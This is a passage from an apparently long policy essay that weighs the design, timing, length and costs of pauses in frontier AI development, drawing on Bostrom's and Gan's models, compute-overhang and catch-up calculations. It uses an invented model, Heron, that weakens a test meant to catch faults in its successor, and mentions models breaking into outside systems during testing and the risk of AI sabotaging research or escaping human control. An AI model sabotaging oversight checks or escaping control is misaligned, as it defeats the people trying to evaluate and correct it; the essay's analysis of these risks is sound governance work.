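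An extension would give CAISI time to finish, but the developer could still ignore the result. Merger agencies can get extra time from companies because they can take those companies to court, but CAISI could not make that threat. OpenAI's framework would leave developers liable for severe harm, but as Khan points out, holding a developer liable after a catastrophe does not undo it. Anthropic's competing framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

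### A worrying result on day 55

Suppose a law stops the developer of an AI model called Heron from releasing it or using it to build its successor for 60 days after training. Training ended on 15 June, so the pause ends on 14 August. On 9 August, an outside evaluator notices that in 3 of 200 long programming tasks, Heron weakened a test meant to catch faults in the next model. This could be deliberate sabotage, or Heron may have misread a badly written instruction. The experiment that would distinguish the two will finish on 30 August, 16 days after the pause ends.

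The table shows what would happen under each design, assuming that an agency ends an extension early if the alarm turns out to be false and that nobody yet knows how to repair real sabotage.

| Design | On 14 August | If the alarm is false | If the sabotage is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end | Heron starts work | No delay | Heron has had 16 days to affect its successor when the result arrives |
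| Condition-based pause that requires an explanation | Heron waits | Work starts on 30 August | Heron waits for a repair, possibly forever |
| Coordinated pausing | Heron and similar models wait, if the auditor treats the finding as a failure | All of them resume once the auditor agrees | All of them wait for a repair |
| 60 days plus a 30-day extension | Heron waits until 13 September at the latest | Work starts on 30 August | The agency needs another power to block Heron after 13 September |
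| Merger-style review, with the developer supplying its logs on 24 August | Heron waits until 23 September at the latest | Work starts on 30 August | The agency must go to court by 23 September |
| OpenAI's review clock | The developer may release Heron | No delay | The developer decides whether to withdraw Heron |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Heron waits | Heron still needs federal approval | The agency can refuse approval |

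OpenAI's clock applies only to public release, so under that design alone Heron could have started work on its successor in June.

The condition-based pause works well in the table because its condition happens to cover the problem. If the law had instead required Heron to pass a fixed list of tests, and Heron had passed them all by day 40, it would have been in use for 15 days before the evaluator noticed anything wrong. A minimum wait leaves time to find problems that nobody thought to put on the list, which is a good reason to combine it with conditions.

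The value of an extension depends on how often late alarms are real. A false alarm delays Heron's developer by 16 days. If nine in ten such alarms were false, extending the pause for ten models would delay nine of them unnecessarily, by a total of 144 days, and prevent the tenth from sabotaging its successor. That seems worthwhile if the sabotage could do lasting damage, but not if the developer would have noticed it within a week anyway.

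The choice of rule would also affect how early evaluators find problems. If the pause ends on a fixed date, a developer loses nothing when evaluators find a problem late, such as on day 55, and might even benefit from delaying their access. If a late finding can extend the pause, the developer has a reason to give evaluators access on the first day.

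## When should a pause come, and how long should it last?

The work people can do during a pause depends on which model they have. Before pretraining, a safety team can study only earlier models. Just before release, it has the finished one, but by then it may be too late to prevent theft or sabotage. In 2026, a philosopher and an economist each treated the timing of a pause as a mathematical problem, and their answers partly conflict.

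### Fast to capability, then a short stop

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He therefore weighs the lives lost to delay against the chance that the launch kills everyone.

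In his simplest calculation, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

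The choice is more interesting if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom finds the date at which these two effects balance:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t is the best wait in years, p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after it. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

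| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait should be longest when safety research makes moderately slow progress. If research barely helps, people die during the wait while the launch becomes only slightly safer. If it works quickly, the risk is soon low enough to launch.

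This version assumes that the developer could launch at any time and that research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom then drops both assumptions and splits the timeline into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause after that. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems.

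| Phase | What researchers are doing | Rate of safety progress | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studying earlier systems and developing theory | Moderate | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, depending on the scenario |
| 2a | Testing and adjusting the finished system | Very fast | Weeks to months |
| 2b | Continuing with help from advanced AI | Fast | About a year |
| 2c | Working on harder problems | Similar to Phase 1 | Several years |
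| 2d | Doing fundamental research | Very slow | No limit |

Bostrom concludes that, across a wide range of assumptions, the best pause starts when AGI is ready and lasts months or a few years. If the developer can also shorten the time before AGI is ready, it is often best to do so, because the productive months of the pause then come sooner.

He also considers a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is. The starting risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, and the developer runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe fails half its tests. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of its tests and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a few tests can hardly distinguish them.

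The best plan in this version is for the developer to launch soon if the system keeps passing the tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. This favours a condition-based pause, although Bostrom warns that regulators could struggle to write precise enough criteria. He adds that testing is valuable only if leaders are willing to let the results change the launch.

### Objections to Bostrom's answer

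Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little. He has argued since 2003 that even very long delays can be justified if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Someone who cares about future generations could accept all of his equations and still refuse to launch at the 19% risk in the table.

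People alive today would also disagree about the date. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old probably would. Bostrom gives reasons to put extra weight on the interests of the worst off, which would mostly shorten the pause.

Another problem is that Bostrom's equations put the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, so they assume the finished system cannot escape while researchers study it in Phase 2. In 2026, however, several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests, before any release. Bostrom does allow for the world becoming more dangerous once near-AGI systems exist, and finds that doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But a doubled death rate is a much milder danger than an escaped system that could kill everyone. If each month of testing carried even a small chance of such an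 escape, a long late pause would look much worse.

The safety windfall is also an assumption. Engineers plausibly learn fastest when they first get the real system, but nobody has measured how much faster. A short late pause would not help with problems that take years of theory to solve. The advice to hurry through Phase 1 also depends on the developer being able to stop at the end of it, and Bostrom notes that the leading company is currently only a few months ahead.

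He does not present his results as policy advice, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Some depend on timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. A pause also prolongs the world's exposure to existing AI, including dangers that better AI might have reduced.

### Is time more valuable late in development?

The AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time to come late, but its reasons are unrelated to delays in medical progress. The group is mainly concerned with the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, and it thinks going too fast is most dangerous near the end of that period. AI systems would also be better by then at alignment research and at helping to design institutions, so each extra month would achieve more.

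This is why the group has doubts about permanently limiting capability research to a small share of a company's computing power. Most of the delay from such a limit would come while models are still fairly weak. The nine-month rule, which requires researchers to use older models, would allow faster progress early on and slow it more later.

The group is confident that strict limits should start by roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members clearly favour imposing strict limits today, while others are neutral or only weakly in favour. All support starting moderate limits now so that governments and companies can learn how to run them.

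They also recognise that waiting for the ideal moment is risky. The government could change its mind before the milestone arrives, or people might not agree that it has arrived until models have passed more dangerous milestones. An early pause sets a precedent and gives officials practice. It can also give companies time to improve their security before they have a more valuable model to protect.

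The argument for a late pause is therefore strongest for work that requires the finished model, such as testing whether it conceals its behaviour, and weak for work that must be finished before the model exists. For Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, a pause in January would help engineers protect the weights, which was one purpose of Anthropic's delay of pretraining. A pause in June would help evaluators.

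### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) includes a danger that Bostrom mostly leaves out, that a model can cause a catastrophe while people are waiting. By catastrophe, Gan means a permanent loss of human control over AI. His calculation covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. Throughout this period, a laboratory divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

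Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. "State hazard" comes from running a model of a given capability and builds up as long as the model is in use. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on the size of the advance, not on how long the advance takes.

During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. A slowdown spreads the same advance over more months, so the total step hazard stays the same and the state hazard grows. If nobody learns anything useful in the extra time, a steady slowdown makes a catastrophe more likely.

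What can make the extra time worthwhile is safety knowledge, which Gan treats as a stock that builds up like savings. Knowledge gained this month reduces the danger of every later model by the same proportion. The danger at any moment is:

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the danger.

Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe by adding up the danger over the whole period. A total of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). In his main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and the danger adds up to 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

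Now suppose the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start and keeps using its usual 5% of computing power for safety research. The knowledge it gains multiplies all later danger by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Running the existing model for another year adds only 0.018, because that model is still fairly weak. The new total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

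Gan took the 75% and 40% from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, in which outside assessors limit each company's risk. He treated that regime as a 12-month pause, then calculated that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce the improvement. Because he started from these figures, they are not evidence that a year's pause would work this well.

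Other forecasts of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. He describes his inputs as judgements rather than estimates. The scenario is most useful for seeing which assumptions change the answer.

### Does an early or a late pause prevent more danger?

In Gan's basic comparison, the benefit of waiting another month is the knowledge gained multiplied by the danger still ahead. The drawback is the danger of running the current model for that month. At the start of the 18 months, the benefit is 0.119 and the drawback is 0.002, so waiting a month reduces the total danger by 0.117.

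A month of pausing is worth less the later it comes. By about month 16, waiting does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. This contradicts the argument for a late pause. Although three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, early research can reduce that danger too, if lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones.

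Gan tests this condition by letting safety research become more productive as models improve, and by letting old knowledge lose value. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if the laboratory pauses for 12 months and, during that time, moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. Without a pause, the chance is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
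|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A much later start is best only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, pausing in the best month instead of immediately reduces the risk by only three percentage points, while the pause itself reduces it by more than 40.

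The best time to start a pause also depends on the speed of development. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months and half of early knowledge fades, the best start moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3, but waiting that long gains only about one percentage point.

Bostrom and Gan disagree mostly about how quickly safety research improves once researchers have a stronger model. Bostrom assumes a burst of progress when the final system arrives, whereas Gan tests at most a gradual tripling. Laboratories could produce evidence on half of this dispute by checking whether alignment and monitoring methods developed on one model still work on the next. An early pause looks better if they usually do, but if each generation makes most of the old methods useless, it makes sense to save more of the time for later.

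### Three tests for a pause

A government might want to limit the danger in any one month and limit the total delay so that a rival country does not overtake it. Gan works out three tests that a pause must pass to stay within both limits.

1. Before the pause begins, the danger must not already have exceeded the monthly limit. A later pause cannot undo the period when it did.
2. During the pause, running the current model must not exceed the limit. The first day is the most dangerous, because safety knowledge grows after that.
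3. The pause must last long enough for its research to keep every later model within the limit, but not longer than the lead over the rival.

He applies these tests to a 12-month pause under the assumptions in the last row of the table above. Each limit below is expressed as the approximate chance of catastrophe over a month if the danger stayed at that level throughout.

| Monthly limit | Pause needed if it starts at once | Start dates that pass with a 12-month pause |
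|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.5 months | None |
| 14% | 23.5 months | Month 13.5 to 15.8 |
| 26% | 16 months | Month 8.5 to 16.7 |
| 39% | 10.5 months | Month 0 to 17.2 |

With the limit set at a 14% monthly chance of losing control of AI, a pause before month 13.5 comes too early, because research is not yet productive enough and much of the knowledge fades. After month 15.8 it comes too late, because the risk already exceeds the limit. The government would have to find a window of less than ten weeks while development was at its fastest. Hardly anyone would accept a monthly risk that high.

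The laboratory does better if it first spends up to a year on safety research alone, then develops new models at the original pace while keeping all its spare computing power on safety. Because its supply of computing power has grown, it can match the old pace with a much smaller share. In Gan's main scenario, this policy keeps the danger within the 5% limit and the delay within 12 months, as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. Below 57%, no policy can meet both limits. Between 57% and 69%, he cannot say whether any policy can.

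A promise to limit both risk and delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it turns out to be half as productive as assumed, the government would have to accept either more danger in some months or a longer delay.

### Why the best length can be all or nothing

Gan also asks how long a pause should last if the only aim is to reduce the chance of catastrophe. He considers a single pause, after which the laboratory develops models exactly as it would have without the pause, only later. The best length is then either zero or the laboratory's whole lead over its rival, and an intermediate length can at most tie with the better of the two.

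In the simplest case, all safety knowledge carries over, and waiting reduces the danger ahead and the danger of running the current model by the same proportion. In the 12-month example, both fall by about 40% after six months. Another month then reduces total danger by about 0.07, compared with 0.117 for the first month. Because the benefit shrinks but never becomes a harm, or the reverse, each later month is worth taking exactly when the first one is.

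If knowledge fades, a short pause can do harm even when a long one would help, but the best choice is still either no pause or a pause that lasts the whole lead. If the government also sets a monthly limit on danger, the best choice is either the shortest pause that meets the limit or one that lasts the whole lead.

This does not show that a year is better than 60 days. The result accounts only for catastrophe risk, and leaves out the lives Bostrom expects earlier AI to save and the services customers lose. It also depends on the twelfth month of research removing as large a share of the remaining danger as the first, while Bostrom expects progress to slow once researchers have solved the easiest problems. Either the losses from delay or this slowdown can make an intermediate length best. Using the whole lead is also risky if nobody knows exactly how long it is.

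### What happens if researchers must use older models?

Gan also uses his scenario to test rules like the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag on the models used for AI research. He sets each rule at the level that would use up the 12-month lead. For the lag, that is 21 months, so his results are not a forecast for a nine-month rule.

The 21-month lag reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 6.8 percentage points, from 75% to about 68%. A 12-month pause near the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, reduces it by 54.8 points. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag increases the chance by 16.8 points.

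The lag does poorly because most of the delay it causes comes near the end, when models are improving fastest and an old model is furthest behind. As a result, laboratories spend longer running very dangerous models. The AI Futures Project considers this late delay an advantage, because it expects powerful models to make safety research much more productive.

Gan's other scenarios partly support that view. Across ten sets of assumptions, the effect of the lag ranges from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point reduction. The lag works best when safety research benefits from the growing supply of computing power. It also does well if the danger continues after the 18 months, because knowledge gained late is then still useful. Anyone proposing a lag should therefore explain what safety work would happen during the extra months, since the lag itself doesn't require any.

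### How long does it take to find a hidden defect?

Both calculations concern much more powerful AI and delays of months or years. A laboratory choosing between a 14-day and a 60-day pause faces a smaller problem, which a hypothetical example can illustrate.

Suppose there is a chance p that Heron has a serious hidden defect. Evaluators are more likely to find it the longer they look, and k is the typical number of days they need. If they find it, there is a chance q that the developer changes its decision, which avoids a loss L. Each day of waiting costs c. The net value of a pause of t days is:

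V(t) = pqL(1 − e^(−t/k)) − ct

The first part is the expected benefit, which rises quickly at first and then levels off as the remaining chance of finding anything new shrinks. The second part is the cost, which rises by the same amount every day. The pause should end when the expected benefit of one more day has fallen to the cost of that day. This gives a best length of:

t = k × ln(pqL / (ck))

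The formula applies when pqL is greater than ck. Otherwise even the first day of a pause costs more than it is worth, so the best length is zero.

Suppose the chance of a defect is 5%, a typical search takes 20 days, each day of waiting costs 1 unit, and the avoidable loss is 10,000 units. These numbers are all made up. The table shows the net value of different pauses in the same units.

| Chance that a finding changes the decision | Best length | Value at the best length | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | Nine months |
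|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 days | 179 | 112 | 178 | 157 | −24 |
| 10% | 18 days | 12 | 11 | −12 | −41 | −224 |
| 4% | 0 days | 0 | −4 | −41 | −70 | −254 |

The chance that anyone acts on a finding matters more here than the exact length of the pause. If that chance is 10%, extending a 14-day pause to the ideal 18 days adds less than one unit of value. Keeping the pause at 14 days but raising the chance to 50% adds about 100 units. A company whose leaders have already promised a launch date would gain more from giving somebody the power to stop the launch than from adding a few days of testing.

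Each tenfold increase in the possible loss, L, adds 46 days to the best length for a pause. Even a loss a million times greater would add only about nine months, because by then evaluators who typically need 20 days would have found almost everything they could. The size of the possible catastrophe therefore cannot justify a pause of several years unless important problems also take years to solve.

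Slower searches justify longer pauses up to a point. With a 50% chance of action, the best pause length rises from 51 to 92 days when the typical search takes 92 days. It then falls as searches get slower, reaching zero when the typical search takes 250 days. Bostrom's formula follows the same pattern, and the wait is longest when progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

The daily cost of a pause depends on what it stops. A company that can sell Heron but cannot use it for capability research loses less each day than one that cannot release it at all. If the daily cost were a quarter as high, the best length with a 10% chance of action would rise from 18 days to 46. A restriction on research use can therefore reasonably last longer than a hold on release.

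The example leaves out tests that reveal little until they finish and defects that appear only after release. It also holds the evaluators' skill and access fixed, although with better access they could finish the search sooner and need a shorter pause.

### Comparing 14 days, 60 days, 90 days and nine months

In the invented example, evaluators find about half of the discoverable defects in 14 days, 95% in 60 days and 99% in 90 days. The last 30 days add little unless some defects take much longer to find than the typical 20 days.

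An evaluation as long as METR's four weeks with GPT-5 would not fit into Anthropic's 14-day wait. It would fit into a 60-day pause and leave about a month for repairs and a second round of tests. OpenAI took about two months to understand its agents' suspicious traffic, which would have used up all 60 days. A 90-day pause would have left another month to respond. These examples show that 14 days is short for anything that needs a new experiment, though they don't show that any particular length is correct.

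A 14-day wait can still serve a narrower purpose. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Two weeks is also enough to rerun existing tests and hear objections from staff who have already seen the results. Anthropic could use its trial to record which findings arrive after day 14, since many serious ones would be a good reason to extend the wait.

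Nine months is hard to justify as a testing period. In the example, its costs exceed its benefits even when a finding has a 50% chance of changing the decision. The AI Futures Project instead proposes it to slow the development of more powerful AI and delay the point at which models can sabotage AI research. Its value should depend on how much a slower pace reduces that danger, which the formula for finding a defect in one model does not measure.

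### How many generations could AI build in a year?

A waiting period also limits how many times AI can improve itself in a year. If every generation must wait P days before it can help build the next, there can be at most 365/P generations a year, even if building a model takes no time.

The actual number is lower because building a model takes time. Heron took 134 days to train. If its developer could not start training a successor until the wait ended, one generation would take 134 days plus the wait.

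| Wait | Maximum generations a year | Generations a year with 134 days of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 2.7 |
| 14 days | 26 | 2.5 |
| 60 days | 6 | 1.9 |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.6 |
| Nine months | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Even the last column exaggerates the effect, because Heron's developer could train the successor with help from older models while Heron waited, and so still produce a new model every 134 days. A 60-day wait would limit the company to six generations a year, but the company produces fewer than three. The limit would slow it only if it could otherwise build each generation in less than 60 days.

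How close companies are to that depends on how much AI speeds up their work. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper does not explain how METR measured improvement or how uncertain the estimate is.

If Heron's 134 days already include such a doubling, people working without AI would have needed about 268. Development would have to become about 1.5 times faster than it is now before the 90-day limit affected the number of generations, 2.2 times faster for the 60-day limit, and almost ten times faster for the 14-day limit. On these numbers, Anthropic's wait guards against a sudden acceleration but hardly slows development at its present speed.

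METR's finding also gives a rough upper bound on how much progress a developer would lose by waiting today. If the developer lost all help from AI during the wait, it would work at about half speed. It would then lose about 7 days of progress in a 14-day wait, 30 in a 60-day wait and 45 in a 90-day wait. The true loss is probably much smaller, because the previous model stays available. The loss would grow if AI did more of the work. If AI made development ten times faster, a developer that lost all of its help for 60 days would lose 54 days of progress.

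The nine-month rule is different because nine months is about twice as long as Heron takes to train. Heron's developer could still produce 2.7 models a year, but each would have to rely on help from a model about two generations old. The rule would mainly make that help worse, and might hardly change the number of generations.

Limiting the number of generations does not limit how much each one improves. A company that could build only four a year might train each for longer or save several new methods for the same model. In Gan's model the step hazard depends on the total advance in capability, so four large steps could be as dangerous as eight small ones. Evaluators would also have fewer intermediate models to study. A waiting period intended to slow recursive self-improvement may therefore need to be longer when a new model is a larger advance than usual.

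## What would a pause cost, and could it be evaded?

A pause can delay the benefits of new models, reduce a developer's revenue and shrink its lead over rivals. A waiting period like Amodei's does not affect sales, but a hold on training can delay every later model.

Delayed benefits are the hardest drawback of a pause to estimate. Gould and Bostock think a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and about 21 million people die in that time. Anyone who accepts that estimate and shares Bostrom's medical hopes for superintelligence should consider even a short wait very harmful unless it makes the launch safer. Someone who expects the next few models to bring slightly better coding tools will think the same wait does very little harm.

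Lost revenue should be easier to see, but the best example is unclear. Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches reports. When the company announced its six-week delay, its shares closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

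### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker. He reasoned that only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months.

If Anthropic leads an American rival by three months, losing six weeks would cut that lead nearly in half. Rivals can do a lot in that time. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. The number of releases doesn't show how much the models improved, but a company that loses six weeks could plausibly lose first place.

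There is more independent evidence on the gap with China. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares when American and Chinese companies released similarly capable models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's estimate of the gap, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* and the AI Futures Project give similar estimates. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also mentions a gap of up to nine months.

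| Estimate | American lead over China | Share of the lead equal to six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 6 to 12 months at most | 12% to 23% |
| Hindustan Times | About 6 months | 23% |
| Epoch, from release dates | About 7 months | 20% |
| ChinaTalk, including internal models | About 9 months | 15% |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | 17% to 35% |

Amodei's estimate therefore agrees reasonably well with the others. But the last column is based on a six-week delay setting progress back by six weeks, which is probably too pessimistic. Lifland estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

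A six-week pause could cost Anthropic a lot of money and still do little to slow AI development. Customers may switch to competitors if its next large model is late, while the research behind later models continues almost as before. A company that wants credit for slowing down should therefore report how much research it stopped, as well as how long it delayed a model.

A planned pause may also save time later. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' unwanted activity.

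The argument is plausible, but the numbers do not clearly support a long pause. OpenAI's two-week halt in August and its September pause together lasted about three weeks. A planned six-week delay would save the company time only if it prevented both of these and another setback, such as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Does progress jump after a pause?

During a pause in training, companies can keep buying chips and building data centres, and researchers can improve their methods through small experiments. When training resumes, developers can use all of this at once, and progress may jump. These unused resources are usually called a compute overhang.

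The size of the jump depends on how fast computing power grows. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. The paper uses the same scenario as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 18 months of full-speed development.

Suppose the developer pauses capability research for P months at the start. It still has to do the same total amount of research, so the time T that it needs afterwards satisfies:

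2^(P/12) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

| Pause | Extra computing power at the end | Extra research speed at the end | Development time after the pause | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 3% | 17.7 months | 5 days |
| 3 months | 41% | 19% | 16.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 12 months | 300% | 100% | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |

A two-week pause produces almost no jump in the developer's speed. A three-month pause makes a noticeable difference, and after a one-year pause the developer works twice as fast as when it stopped. In all three cases it recovers more than half of the lost time, because it misses research when it has few chips and makes up for it later with many more. In Gan's extreme example, a 36-month pause, development that would have taken 18 months takes less than four.

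These results exclude better methods, which would make the overhang larger. They also assume that companies keep buying chips at the same rate even when they cannot train with them. If they bought fewer, the overhang would be smaller. Gan chose the six-month doubling time for illustration. If computing power doubled every year instead, development after a 12-month pause would take 13.6 months rather than 11.2.

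A long pause could therefore leave evaluators with less time to study each new model once work resumes. They would have learned something during the pause, but a government might still want to limit the size of the first training runs afterward. Amodei's waiting period mostly avoids this problem, because training continues and few chips sit unused.

### How long would a rival need to catch up?

Gan uses the same growth in computing power to study a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower improves by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap in capability each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

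If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, a halted leader stays ahead for this long:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap when the leader halts, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. A follower that copied nothing would need six months to close a six-month gap. One that relied heavily on copying would take longer, because the halted leader produces nothing new to copy.

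In Gan's main scenario, the follower takes 12 months, and copying supplies 81% of its progress at the start. Gan used the AI Futures Project's estimate of 12 months as an input, so his calculation shows what has to be true for that estimate to hold but doesn't confirm it.

Suppose both countries agree to pause. The gap between them stays the same, but each country's computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower needs to catch up if it secretly resumes research.

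| Months since the pause began | Time a secret programme needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster and faster, which costs more. In Gan's calculation of when the cost becomes too high, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, in arbitrary units, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and one that is caught ends up in a race. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is all it gains from the agreement compared with a race.

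With these values, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. That happens 18.9 months into the pause, but that date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worthwhile |
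| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

Gan says he has no evidence to guide some of the values he assigns to each country, so nobody should use month 18.9 as a treaty date. Deterrence is also weak in his example, because a country that cheats has a 68% chance of getting away with it. If he replaces his moderate risks with the much higher ones from his own scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that neither country would believe the other's threat to restart one.

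His more general point, which depends less on the numbers, is that an agreement both sides can enforce in its first month may be unenforceable two years later, even if neither has cheated and the gap between them looks the same. This matters for a pause of a year or more, but the catch-up time hardly changes during a pause of 14 to 90 days.

Gan also considers what happens if the leader slows down alone while the follower races. In his scenario, a 12-month pause with safety research reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. Making the leader use older models for research raises the chance to 87%, because the follower can catch up near the end, when both countries' models are most dangerous. A nine-month rule like the AI Futures Project's could therefore work badly if China ignored it.

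The 29% holds only if the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%.

### Would a pause also slow the companies that copy?

The AI Futures Project replies that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms and weights to steal. If China were still about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. The group also thinks a pause could leave America further ahead if companies used the time to prevent theft, since a lead is worth little if others can quickly copy it.

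Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap by copying American models through distillation.

How much a pause would shrink the American lead over China depends on the kind of pause. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the lead might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on AI-assisted research would probably shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect them to eliminate it.

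A waiting period could let a competitor start learning from a released model before its developer can use it for capability research. Under a 60-day wait, the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, releases it on 15 July but cannot use it for this research until 14 August. A Chinese laboratory that got access on release day could have a month's head start. Under a nine-month wait, the head start would be eight months. The developer could reduce this advantage by restricting access or detecting distillation.

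Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important gap is the one that would exist after America slowed down. Estimating it requires separating what China can do with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets from the United States. Both can change quickly. Anthropic says its new defences may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

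Better defences would increase the American lead, giving the United States more time to pause. But they would also weaken the argument that an American pause slows China, because a Chinese company that no longer relied on American models would lose little when those models stopped improving.

New chip controls could also widen the US lead. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the rule would add six months to the lead, but warns that the department may not enforce it. Parrack thinks the United States could also rebuild its lead after losing some of it. A top American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would let it do research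 about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability.

A larger lead may not make anyone more willing to pause. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be to pause, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, politicians can always say that the lead is still too small.

### How could a developer get around a pause?

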